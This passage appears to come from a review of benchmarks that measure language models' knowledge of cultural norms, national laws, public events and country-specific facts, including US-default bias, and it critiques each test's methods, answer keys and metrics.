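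The two Koreas make a cleaner comparison because the questions for both were in Korean. GPT-4 scored 31.6 points higher on South Korea. Many of its wrong answers about the North were right for the South, and some used words that only South Koreans use. The answer key for the North may be weaker than the others, however. Myung and colleagues required the people who supplied answers to have lived in the place for more than half their lives, but couldn't find enough North Koreans who had.

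The errors about other places were often stereotypes. Reviewers classified nearly half of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia this way. When asked about food in West Java, it kept answering with seblak, a famous local dish. Models similarly exaggerated national character in the value surveys.

Local people didn't always agree either. On average, about three of the five gave the most common answer to a question. Accepting any of their answers allows for this variety, but makes a question easier where people disagree, because more answers count as correct. The software that compares words can also make a question harder, by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form.

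*BLEnD* and *CulturalBench* also differ on whether a model from a particular country does better on questions about that country. In *BLEnD*, Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored highest on China. In *CulturalBench*, a later Qwen model and DeepSeek V3 did worse than GPT-4o on East Asia. The first result comes from questions in Chinese and the second from questions in English, so Qwen's advantage in *BLEnD* may come as much from its ability in Chinese as from its knowledge of China.

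### Advice that has to respect a norm or a law

People who are about to break a foreign custom or law usually don't know to ask about it. Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) therefore tested in *SafeWorld* whether models mention the relevant norm or law unprompted. They assembled 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 public policies, mostly laws and regulations, for 50 countries. From these they made 2,342 user queries of four types, each requiring a different response. One norm is that a green hat is an offensive gift in China, because it suggests that the wearer's partner is unfaithful. The queries in this table are invented examples of the four types.

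| Type | Query | Response required |
|---|---|---|
| Specific answer | I've bought a colleague in Beijing a green hat. How should I wrap it? | Warn about the norm that the gift breaks |
| Comprehensive answer | I've bought a colleague a green hat. How should I wrap it? | Cover the places where the gift could offend |
| Refusal | Whose gift customs are more sensible, China's or France's? | Decline to rank them |
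| Direct answer | I've bought a colleague in Beijing a box of tea. How should I wrap it? | Help, without a needless warning |

The comprehensive type is an unspecified prompt, the only type for which Yin and colleagues want an answer covering several countries. The refusal type is harder to defend, since a law student may have good reason to ask which of two countries' rules works better. Yin and colleagues based the types on a survey of 21 people from eight countries. Just over half wanted all three response types offered, including refusal.

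An LLM judge first classifies the response by type. For the specific and comprehensive queries, it also lists every norm or law that the response cites and compares this list with the reference guidelines for the query. Two scores come out of the comparison:

faithfulness = cited guidelines that match the reference ÷ all cited guidelines

coverage score = reference guidelines that the response cites ÷ all reference guidelines

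Suppose a response cites four guidelines, and two of them are among the three in the reference. Its faithfulness is 2/4 = 0.5 and its coverage score is 2/3 = 0.67. A third measure, factuality, is the share of cited guidelines that another model could confirm from online sources, whether or not they are in the reference.

A low faithfulness score can mean that a model is wrong or merely that it is thorough, because a specific query has only one reference guideline, the one that the user is about to break. A response that warns about the green hat and adds three other true and relevant points about gifts in China gets a perfect coverage score but a faithfulness score of only 0.25.

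| Model | Coverage score | Faithfulness | Factuality | Right type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 0.141 | 0.560 | 0.268 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.617 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4-turbo, with the reference guidelines in the prompt | 0.507 | 0.347 | 0.568 | 0.332 |
| Zephyr-7B, before the extra training | 0.167 | 0.088 | 0.521 | 0.278 |
| SafeWorldLM (Zephyr-7B after it) | 0.521 | 0.149 | 0.628 | 0.473 |

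None of the 11 existing models gave the right type of response more than 30% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four types. Even with the reference guidelines in its prompt, GPT-4-turbo included only about half of them in its answers, so lack of knowledge wasn't its main obstacle.

### Training a model to mention the guideline

Yin and colleagues tried to fix this by training SafeWorldLM from Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same query, one good and one bad, to make the good response more likely relative to the bad one. Of the 45,746 pairs, 26,382 had a bad response of the wrong type, such as simply helping to wrap the green hat. In the other 19,364, the bad response was of the right type but cited a false guideline, such as that green hats offend the elderly.

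The small model's coverage score tripled, from 0.167 to 0.521, and passed GPT-4-turbo's. SafeWorldLM scored 0.149 on faithfulness, below GPT-4-turbo's 0.162, so the abstract is wrong to claim that it beats every competitor on all dimensions. Raters from nine countries preferred SafeWorldLM's responses to GPT-4o's, with a winning rate 18 to 20 points higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

A version trained only on pairs where the bad response had the wrong type gave the right type most often (0.516), and one trained only on pairs where the bad response had false guidelines had the highest factuality (0.676). Choosing the right type of response and getting the facts right thus seem to be partly separate problems.

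The comparison with GPT-4-turbo favors SafeWorldLM. Yin and colleagues kept the test's guidelines out of the training data, but they wrote the training queries by the same method and used the same four query types. SafeWorldLM was trained on thousands of examples of when the test requires a warning or a refusal, and the other models weren't. Its better score for response type may largely come from learning these conventions. The human raters' preference for its responses is better evidence that the training made them more useful.

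### When a model proposes the right answers

GPT-4-turbo wrote the guidelines. Yin and colleagues asked it for 100 norms and policies for each of the 50 most populous countries, and later for regional and ethnic variations. Command-R, a model that can search the web, then judged whether each one was well known in the country, and GPT-4-turbo judged it again. Three local people reviewed each one that passed both checks.

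People can only remove false norms in this process, so any norm that GPT-4-turbo didn't generate is missing from the set. Real customs that aren't "well known" may also be dropped. Norway, New Zealand and Jamaica are absent because their populations are too small. The set can reveal when a model fails to use common knowledge about large countries, but not how much models don't know, because it is limited to what GPT-4-turbo knew in 2024.

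This also puts better models at a disadvantage, because a newer model's faithfulness score drops if it warns about a real norm that GPT-4-turbo missed. The factuality score partly corrects for this, but only when someone has described the norm online.

Yin and colleagues checked the laws less thoroughly than the norms because they ran out of money for human reviewers and relied on the models instead. They had first tried this on 50 examples, where the models' verdicts correlated with people's at 0.92. The risk is that legal errors go unnoticed, as in the paper's own example of regional variation, which describes cow slaughter as banned by India's national law but allowed in states such as West Bengal. India has no such national law, because its constitution leaves the matter to the states.

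GPT-4-turbo both wrote the queries and judged the responses, which gave it an advantage and makes its low coverage score stronger evidence. It scored only 0.380, so it often left out norms and laws that it had generated itself.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to this failure in *NORMCRAFT*, using 483 of the cultural queries. One model listed the norms that might apply, and a second, the small Qwen3.5-4B, received the list and answered the user. On its own, Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a reference norm in 52.4% of its responses. This rose to 72.7% with a list from the untrained Qwen3.5-9B and 84.3% with one from Claude Opus 5.5. Having Qwen3.5-4B reason first, without a list, raised the figure only to 57.6%, so much of the gain probably came from the larger models' knowledge.

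These percentages aren't comparable with the 2024 scores. Zhang and colleagues count a response as covered if it cites at least one reference norm, so the earlier example with two out of three would score 1 instead of 0.67. Two people checked 200 responses and broadly agreed with the LLM judge about which norms they contained. This check supports the judge's decisions but didn't test the reference list, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the list may be missing valid practices. They also left out the legal queries, so their results don't show how newer models handle the laws.

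*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know whom a norm applies to. Its 3,323 norms, some taken from *SafeWorld*, are either universal, such as the ban on torture, or specific to a culture, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. Six of the 21 models classified at least 97% of the norms correctly, while GPT-4.1 misclassified 70% of the universal norms as culture-specific.

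The researchers then gave the models false statements, for example that a Chinese table rule applies to everyone. The six models that were best at sorting still accepted the error or added another in 40% to 42% of cases. Excluding one model that mostly refused the task, the range across all models was 29% to 51%. Liang and colleagues call these responses harmful, even when the mistake is about something as minor as chopstick etiquette.

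The answer key may again contain errors. Some of the false statements assign a norm to a neighbouring country, and neighbours often share norms. Japanese people also avoid standing chopsticks in rice, so a model that accepts the rule as Japanese would be correct but could be marked wrong if the key lists only China. Two thirds of the "universal" norms come from existing safety and ethics datasets. One of these, Social Chemistry 101, draws on an American advice column and Reddit posts, so some of the norms that GPT-4.1 labelled specific may be American.

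## Knowledge of law, policy and public events in named countries

When a question names a country, the model doesn't have to guess whose rules apply, but it can still get them wrong. It may never have learned the rule, may have learned it but fail to recall it, or may misread the text of the rule when it is in the prompt. Adding the text to the prompt can fix the first two problems but not the third.

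### Recalling a policy and reading one

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyBench, which has about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American public policy. The questions draw on 721 policies from the repository of China's State Council and 603 from the websites of 12 US federal departments. These are official documents, whereas the policies in *SafeWorld* came from a model's memory. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 answered questions at three levels.

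| Level | Example | China, average score | US, average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | On what date did the US–Philippines nuclear agreement enter into force? | 51.0% | 54.1% |
| Understanding | Which category of a clean energy programme is for projects that mainly benefit low-income households? | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Application | What does a local government pay if the cost of a disaster-relief project rises? | 73.9% | 69.7% |

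Bao and colleagues conclude that models consistently do better on US policy than on Chinese policy, with overall averages of 62.4% and 61.0%. But the models do better on US policy only at the first two levels, and at the third they do better on Chinese policy.

The Chinese advantage may come from the mix of questions. Models are good at calculations, which make up 37% of the Chinese application questions and 20% of the American ones. Many of these calculations need little knowledge of policy. The disaster-relief question gives a project cost of $2 million, a federal share of 80% and a cost increase of 1.91%, so a model only has to do the arithmetic. The answer key for this question may also be wrong, because it gives the local share of the increase ($7,640) instead of the local share of the whole cost ($407,640).

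Scores also depend heavily on which models write the wrong options. In a test by Bao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84% when several models wrote the wrong options and 49% when GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the options. Nobody matched the Chinese and American questions for difficulty, so a gap of three to five points between the countries is weak evidence that models know one country's policy better.

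QwQ-32B, a Chinese model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on recall of Chinese policy and 6 points lower on recall of US policy. Both models answered the same questions, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets can't explain the reversal, and their knowledge seems to differ.

Under the paper's formal definition of the task, the model answers from the policy's text, but the scores suggest recall from memory. A model that could read the agreement with the Philippines would be unlikely to get its date wrong. Four experts who had the texts scored 82% at the recall level. Guessing would score between 25% and 50%, depending on how many questions are true-or-false.

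*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests reading comprehension rather than knowledge. It uses 500 Chinese and 500 English passages from government websites for three kinds of task: interpreting a clause, proposing a solution to a problem, and judging whether something complies with the policy. The paper's worked examples include the policy text in the prompt.

The 11 models averaged 57% on the Chinese texts and 64% on the English ones. Since the models were given the texts, this gap probably reflects how well they read Chinese more than what they know about China. The texts are labelled by language, not country, so the English score isn't a score for the United States either. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did best on the Chinese texts, with 79%.

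Models sometimes answered incorrectly even when they had the text. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score, 77%. In one case, two small models added a data privacy requirement that the policy didn't contain.

### One set of facts under three legal systems

Law allows a closer comparison between countries, because a researcher can keep the facts of a case the same and change only the place. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for China, California and Germany, with 6,149 questions on contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it. In Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards.

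The researchers designed the wrong options to attract a model that applies one place's law in another. For each of 55 legal issues, they wrote at least three error templates, which a model then turned into answer options. The options below are invented examples for a question about the 16-year-old in Germany.

| Type of error | Wrong option |
|---|---|
| Another place's rule | The contract stands unless the teenager chooses to cancel it (the Californian rule) |
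| Reversed conclusion | The contract binds the teenager even if the parents object |
| Overgeneralised rule | Nobody under 18 can ever make a contract |
| Wrong legal source | The parents must approve, under a law that deals with something else |

The Chinese rule would work poorly as an incorrect option here, because it also depends on a guardian's approval. The researchers checked for such overlaps so that each question had only one defensible answer. They also banned words that would reveal which legal system an option came from.

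In the first of three tasks, the model answers for one named place. In the second, each option gives a conclusion for each of three places, and the model picks the option that has all three right. In the third, the model matches each place to a conclusion from a pool.

| Model | One place | All three in one option | Matching each place | Citations for one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 60.0 |
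| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 52.2 |

Before lawyers reviewed the questions for the first two columns, the researchers kept only those on which GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. This removed many of the questions that would have exposed gaps in the models' knowledge, so the near-perfect scores don't show that models know nearly all of the law.

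The researchers interpret the low matching scores as a failure to connect each conclusion with the right legal system. This explanation fits Llama 3.3 70B, which got California right on 78% of questions but all three places right on only 28%. It fits GPT-5.6 less well. If GPT-5.6's scores for the individual places cover the same questions, then when it didn't get all three right, it was right about China only 7% of the time, California 5% and Germany 12%. A model that confused two places would still get the third right. Missing all three looks more like trouble with the answer format, so Claude's 87% is probably a better guide to what current models can do.

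The researchers don't report how often models chose each type of wrong option, so it's unclear how many of the mistakes came from applying another country's rule.

When asked about one place at a time, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B scored 95% on China and 90% on California, but 57% on Germany. Several other small models from Chinese developers had a similar gap.

The last column gives each model a score from 0 to 100 for the laws it cited. The score combines the share of the model's citations that are correct with the share of the correct sources that the model cited. No model scored above 68, even on questions about a single place, so models often picked the right conclusion without citing the right law.

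Recalling a law is harder for language models than choosing the right conclusion from four options. In *CLaw* (2025), a test of Chinese statutes, models were about a third as accurate at identifying the exact paragraph as at identifying only the article, and Chinese models did best.

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested recall with questions closer to those the public asks. They turned 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit into short scenarios, removed words that pointed to a particular country, and set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer, cite a law and summarise it. Two lawyers then looked up each law.

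Error rates differed between the three cities by more than chance would explain, even though all three have laws in English. The study counted small and large errors separately. One Californian answer gave the correct 21-day limit for returning a tenant's deposit but cited the wrong subsection. A Sydney answer about a defendant who flees before a court date cited a section on appeals against parole decisions. Models were less likely to be wrong when they gave the same answer repeatedly, so asking the same question several times is a rough way to spot unreliable answers.

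### Legal tests in Latin America, South Asia and Africa

Few tests cover the law of poorer countries. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 41 legal benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. Only six were from Latin America, and all of them covered Brazil.

One test has 1,042 questions on ten areas of Colombian law. Law students and the project's legal team wrote them, and legal experts edited nearly all of them. Fifteen models answered without internet access. On multiple-choice questions, scores ranged from 58% to 91%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest. On questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, which measures agreement with an expert's answer rather than the share of answers that were right. Only about half of the laws that models cited were correct. The others were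 the wrong law or didn't exist.

These errors would be hard for a layperson to notice. Models whose answers seemed more relevant to the question tended to be less correct, with a correlation of −0.46 across the 15 models. The multiple-choice scores ranked the models in almost the same order as the written answers, so they are useful for choosing between models, but they make the models look more trustworthy than they are.

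*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tests models on the public exams that lawyers in India have to pass, and has lawyers grade the written answers. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025), advanced law students compared models' work with a junior lawyer's. The models often matched or beat the lawyer at drafting documents and spotting legal issues, but their legal research frequently contained invented material. Drafting and issue spotting depend more on general legal skill, which transfers between countries, while research depends on knowing Indian law.

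At least two tests cover Bangladeshi law. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) uses real questions from citizens, and *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) follows the bar exam syllabus. Bangladeshi law is a difficult case because it combines British colonial statutes, later acts of parliament, Islamic law on personal status and the customary law of indigenous communities. A model that can answer questions about English law will handle much of the vocabulary but may still give the wrong rule.

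Tests of African law are rarer still, if any of this kind exist. Few tests anywhere cover public services. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, lists only a few earlier government benchmarks, on public health guidance and citizens' questions in the United Kingdom and on government affairs in China. For most countries, nobody has measured whether a chatbot can correctly explain how to register a birth or claim a pension.

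### Events and national statistics

Tests of public facts cover more countries. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests recall of notable events from 2015 to April 2025. Its questions are based on news reports linked from Wikipedia's lists of each year's events in 22 countries. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions and answers, including 17,370 pairs in English, and nine models answered the questions from memory.

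Twelve of the 22 countries trailed the United States by at least 20 percentage points, and the largest gap was 41 points. The dates of the events explain only a little of the difference. Some of the models finished training in 2023, and 78% of the questions about the Democratic Republic of Congo concern 2023 to 2025, compared with 31% of those about the United States. But when Almeida and colleagues repeated the comparison with only events before 2023, nine countries still trailed by at least 20 points, and the largest gap was 40.

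Scores for single countries are less certain. Only 31 of the English questions about the Democratic Republic of Congo concern events before 2023, so chance can move a model's score on them by about 17 points in either direction.

On events before 2023, the models' average accuracy for a country had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its GDP, 0.55 with its Human Development Index and 0.15 with its population. The size of a country's economy therefore seems to matter more than how well off its people are, perhaps because large economies get more international news coverage. That explanation would fit *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which links factual recall to model size and to how often a topic appears in text.

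The events in *TiEBe* aren't equally famous. One on the American list may have made headlines worldwide, while one on Papua New Guinea's may have appeared in a single local paper. *WorldBench*, by Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), avoids this problem by asking for the same statistic, such as population, for each country. According to Curran and colleagues, it found that models consistently knew less about countries in sub-Saharan Africa than in North America. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) adds that errors were much more common for poorer countries. Because the questions are the same for every country, *WorldBench* gives clearer evidence of unequal knowledge than *TiEBe* does, but it covers only statistics and older models.

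A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it can recall on request. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts in the test and 94.5% of the rare ones, but the gap between popular and rare facts was far larger for recall. The study doesn't compare countries. If the same holds for events in Ethiopia, adding more Ethiopian text to the training data may help less than improving the model's recall of what it has already learned.

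### Whether search closes the gap

When a model can't recall a fact, the obvious remedy is to let it look the fact up. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, tested this with 600 claims from the news, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true. Each model labeled the claims true, false or unclear in three conditions: from memory, with a tool for looking up Wikipedia pages, and with the news article that settled the claim.

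| Model | Region | Memory | Wikipedia tool | Right article supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Global North | 74.7% | 42.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | Global South | 55.3% | 23.3% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Global North | 92.0% | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Global South | 77.7% | 34.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Global North | 89.0% | 88.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Global South | 75.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |

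Here the Global South means Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and the whole Asia-Pacific region counts as North. The gap between the two was 14 to 19 points when the models answered from memory and at most 2 points when they had the right article. The Wikipedia tool didn't narrow the gap much for any model, and doubled it for Claude.

Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as a wrong answer, so their description of GPT-4o and Claude with Wikipedia as worse than random guessing is misleading. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o answered "unclear" to 396 of the 600 claims, up from 184 without it. When GPT-4o gave a definite answer, it was right 97% of the time with Wikipedia and 94% from memory. Claude was right 92% of the time in both cases. All three models accepted fewer false claims as true when they had Wikipedia. For GPT-4o the number fell from 21 to 4, though it also judged far fewer claims.

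The tool made the models more cautious, especially about regions that Wikipedia covers poorly. Wikipedia often has nothing about a local news story, so "unclear" is a sensible answer in those cases. This is safer than a confident mistake, but a user in Nairobi gets fewer answers than one in New York.

The condition that supplied the right article shows what perfect search could achieve. This test is easy because the article supplied for each false claim was the fact-check that debunked it. Similarly, in *ListQA*, supplying the relevant Wikipedia page more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score. In both tests, finding the right document was a much bigger obstacle than reading it.

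Today's chatbots can search the whole web and are much better at using tools than the models Coelho and colleagues tested in late 2024. They probably close more of the gap, but no one seems to have compared regions yet using current models with live search.

Retrieving relevant legal text does not guarantee a correct answer. *CrossLex* tested models with a search tool that identified the relevant jurisdiction and retrieved its laws. With the tool, models chose the correct answer more often in some settings, but it did little to improve the score that requires both a correct answer and correct citations. Manrique and colleagues cite a study in which commercial research tools for American lawyers answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time, even with retrieval. These tools search some of the best-organised legal databases in the world, so similar tools for other countries are unlikely to do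 better without good collections of local law.

Collections of legal texts can be hard to assemble. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* uses English statutes from the Bangladeshi government's website, but the Bangla versions had to come from published books. When a question depended on a schedule attached to a statute, the model received an English text even if the question was in Bangla.

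Retrieval can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A search that returns a repealed law, or another country's law on the same subject, could mislead a model just as false etiquette rules in the prompt did. A search tool for legal questions therefore needs to check the country and date of each result as well as its topic.

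## Which country's facts models give when none is named

People who ask about a public holiday or an emergency number rarely name their country, so a model that can answer for fifty countries still has to select one. LocQA, from Google Research and two universities, tests which country's answer models give. Its 44 questions cover facts such as the shape of a stop sign, the number of seats in parliament, the first workday of the week and the longest word in the dictionary. Each has answers for 49 locales, for a total of 2,156 question-answer pairs. Mor-Lan and colleagues put the questions to 32 models in all 12 of the dataset's languages, and the language was the only clue to the country.

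### Counting American answers

The first measure covers the 11 languages other than English:

US bias = share of replies that include the American answer − share expected by coincidence

For each question, the expected share is the proportion of the language's locales where the right answer matches the American one. Italian is a simple case because its only locale in LocQA is Italy. Suppose a model answers these two questions in Italian.

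| Question | Answer in Italy | Answer in the US | Model's reply | Observed | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the days of the weekend? | Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What is the national emergency phone number? | 112 | 911 | 911 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Over both questions, the observed share is 100%, the expected share is 50%, and the US bias is 0.5. If the model had answered 112 to the second question, the bias would be zero. If it had listed 112 for Italy and 911 for the United States, the bias would still be 0.5.

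On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of the models' replies, against 26% expected by coincidence, so the average US bias was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Many replies that contained the American answer also contained the right local answer, so a bias of 0.24 doesn't mean that 24% of replies were wrong.

| What the model did | Example | Share of replies |
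|---|---|---|
| Added the American answer to a correct local one | Gave the phone codes of Korea, the US and Japan to a question in Korean | 17.5% |
| Chose the local answer that matches the American one | Gave 911 to a question in Spanish, which is right for Mexico but not Spain | 8.7% |
| Replaced the local answer | Gave 1787 when asked in French when the constitution was signed | 6.5% |
| Used the US as a point of comparison | Explained Spanish verb forms by contrast with English | 1.4% |

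The replies in the third row, about one in 15 of all replies, are the most harmful because they give a user in France a wrong answer with nothing to correct it. A Korean user who gets the right code along with two unnecessary ones is harmed very little.

The measure also penalises thorough replies in languages with several locales. LocQA counts the United States as one of 20 Spanish-speaking locales, so a reply that lists the answer for all of them always includes the American one. The American answer's observed share is then 100%, while its expected share is usually much lower, and the measure counts the difference as US bias.

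Vague replies, by contrast, lower the measured US bias. The LLM judge found no usable answer in 18.2% of replies overall, and in 5% to 51% of replies from individual models. Models that gave more usable answers tended to have a higher US bias (correlation 0.80). Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores without the unusable replies, and the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

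A more serious gap is that the judge looked only for the American answer and those of locales where the language is spoken. The Japanese code in the reply about phone codes therefore had no effect on the score. The average of 0.24 is good evidence that American answers appear more often than they would by coincidence. To show that models favour the United States over other foreign countries, a study would have to count Japanese or British answers in the same way.

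The bias was highest, at 0.30, for questions about the state and the country, and was only 0.05 for questions about law. But the law category has only three questions, and two of them have yes-or-no answers, which often match the American answer by chance. Other legal questions, such as those about the drinking age and parental leave, are in the state category. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that models don't default to American law. Wang and Suresh's longer questions about tax, work and benefits test this better.

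### Countries that share a language

The second measure compares countries that share a language:

representation = country's share of the matches in the model's replies ÷ its expected share

A score of 1 means the country gets its expected share, and a lower score means it is under-represented. An answer shared by several countries counts as a match for all of them.

Suppose three countries share a language, and the emergency number is 911 in A and B and 112 in C. If a model picked one country at random and gave its number, it would say 911 two-thirds of the time. Each of those replies would match both A and B, so the expected shares of matches are 40% each for A and B and 20% for C.

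| Country | Expected share | Score if the model replies "911" | Score if the model replies "911 or 112" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 33 ÷ 40 = 0.83 |
| B | 40% | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 33 ÷ 40 = 0.83 |
| C | 20% | 0 ÷ 20 = 0 | 33 ÷ 20 = 1.67 |

In the last column, C appears over-represented because its answer is unusual, even though the model gave the right number for all three countries. The expected shares suit a model that gives one answer, not one that lists several.

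Across the 32 models, the same countries tended to come out ahead or behind.

| Language | Over-represented | Under-represented |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |
| French | France | Haiti, Democratic Republic of Congo, Mali |

When a model lists several countries, those with unusual answers should score higher. This may partly explain why Spain and the United States lead in Spanish, since their answers often differ from those of Latin American countries. It is less likely to explain the low scores of Australia and New Zealand, because they also have unusual answers, such as the emergency numbers 000 and 111.

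Countries with more speakers of the language generally scored higher. The correlation between a country's score and the logarithm of its number of speakers was 0.64, and a tenfold increase in speakers was associated with a score about 0.19 higher. But the number of speakers leaves much unexplained. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, is under-represented even though it has more French speakers than any country except France. Wealth may also affect these scores, since in *TiEBe*, the test of news events, models' accuracy followed the size of a country's economy much more closely than its population.

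### Is the local fact missing, or merely not chosen?

A model that gives an American answer to a question in French may not have learned the French answer, or may have learned it but not given it. The model had clearly learned the local fact in the 17.5% of replies that contained both answers. Either explanation could account for the 6.5% that contained only the American answer.

Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the questions with the locale stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Models still gave some American answers. The more accurate a model was, the larger the share of its mistakes that contained the American answer. The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those with more than 70% accuracy. They conclude that making models larger won't remove the US default.

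A better model can give the American answer in a larger share of its mistakes and still make fewer such mistakes in total. Suppose one model gets 400 questions out of 1,000 wrong and gives the American answer in 40 of them, or 10%. A better model gets 100 wrong and gives the American answer in 25, or 25%. The judge also had to record the American answer when a reply mentioned it only for comparison, so some of the mistakes counted as American may have had nothing to do with the United States.

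Veselovsky and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models often have the local fact. They asked seven models which of two answers, such as an American and a Russian first name, was more likely. One version of the question was in Russian and named no country, and another was in English and began with "I live in Russia". They did the same for Turkish, French and Bengali.

The models usually did at least 10 percentage points better in English with the country named. The gap was 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the 70B version, and 35 and 22 points for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. As with GPT-4o's pumpkins, much of the failure came from selecting the wrong fact rather than lacking the right one. Some of the gap may come from weak command of the local language. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Aya 8B, a small model, in Bengali.

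When no country was named, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Refusing is reasonable when a question lacks necessary information, but a user who expects a local answer may find it unhelpful.

### Which country models pick when any would do

LocQA's questions are written as if the user has a particular country in mind. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) instead uses open questions about culture that can be answered for any country, such as which sacred texts people study. The prompt told the model to choose a place and answer for it.

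OpenAI's GPT-5.1 drafted questions on 66 topics, from religion and manners to trade, and the researchers removed any that hinted at a location. They asked eight models the remaining questions in 24 languages. GPT-4o-mini then listed the countries in each reply, and was 98% accurate in a manual check of 264 replies in four languages. The eight models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results describe fairly small or old models.

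In about two thirds of cases, the models chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. The share was 31% for English and 83% for Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. The prompt's language therefore strongly influences which country a model picks when it has to choose one, and models don't usually pick the United States when the prompt is in a language other than English.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues then excluded countries where the prompt's language is official. Japan came first in five of the eight models and tied for first in Gemini, while the United States came first in the other two. The United States also led on politics, the economy, history and geography. This fits the LocQA results, where US bias was high for questions about the state and low for questions about leisure and culture.

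Across all the languages, Japan has 39% more mentions than the United States. The count favors Japan because it excludes countries where the prompt's language is spoken. Models name foreign countries most often in English, where mentions of the United States are left out. Without the English and Japanese prompts, Japan's lead falls to 18%, and each country is ahead in 11 of the other 22 languages. The United States leads in Korean, Persian and Swahili, for example, and Japan in Chinese, Russian and Spanish.

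Even in English, with American mentions included, the models still named Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times versus 2,028). Perhaps this is because people write about Japan especially often when they want an example of a distinctive culture. Every country is a valid choice in this test, but a user who wants ideas from around the world will hear about Japan repeatedly.

Other tests without a named country also give mixed results. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), models produced metaphors for concepts such as time, death and success. With no culture named, their metaphors for time and death were closer to their metaphors for the United States than to those for some other cultures. For success, they were sometimes closer to another culture's metaphors. For everyday norms, by contrast, all four models' default ratings were closest to their own ratings for the United States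 or Australia.

### What instruction tuning changes

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open base models of 4 to 72 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. US bias was higher after tuning in every model family, but the imbalance between countries that share a language usually shrank.

Both changes may come from longer answers. Tuned models gave more valid answers per question, and the models whose number of answers grew most also had the largest increase in US bias, with a correlation of 0.95. Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards models for being inclusive, and that they then add the United States as the standard extra example.

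The US bias calculation probably exaggerates this link, because it counts a reply in full if the American answer appears anywhere in it. A model that lists more answers will therefore tend to score higher even if it doesn't favour the United States. The comparison is good evidence that tuned models mention American facts more often, but weaker evidence that they are more likely to leave out the local fact.

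Fernandez de Landa and colleagues similarly compared eight pairs of models, in English only. Evenness in this table is normalised entropy, which is 1 when a model mentions every place on its list equally often and approaches 0 when it nearly always mentions the same one.

| Average per model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
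| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Mentions of Russia | 26 | 3 |
| Different places named | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Questions without a usable answer | 243 | 13 |

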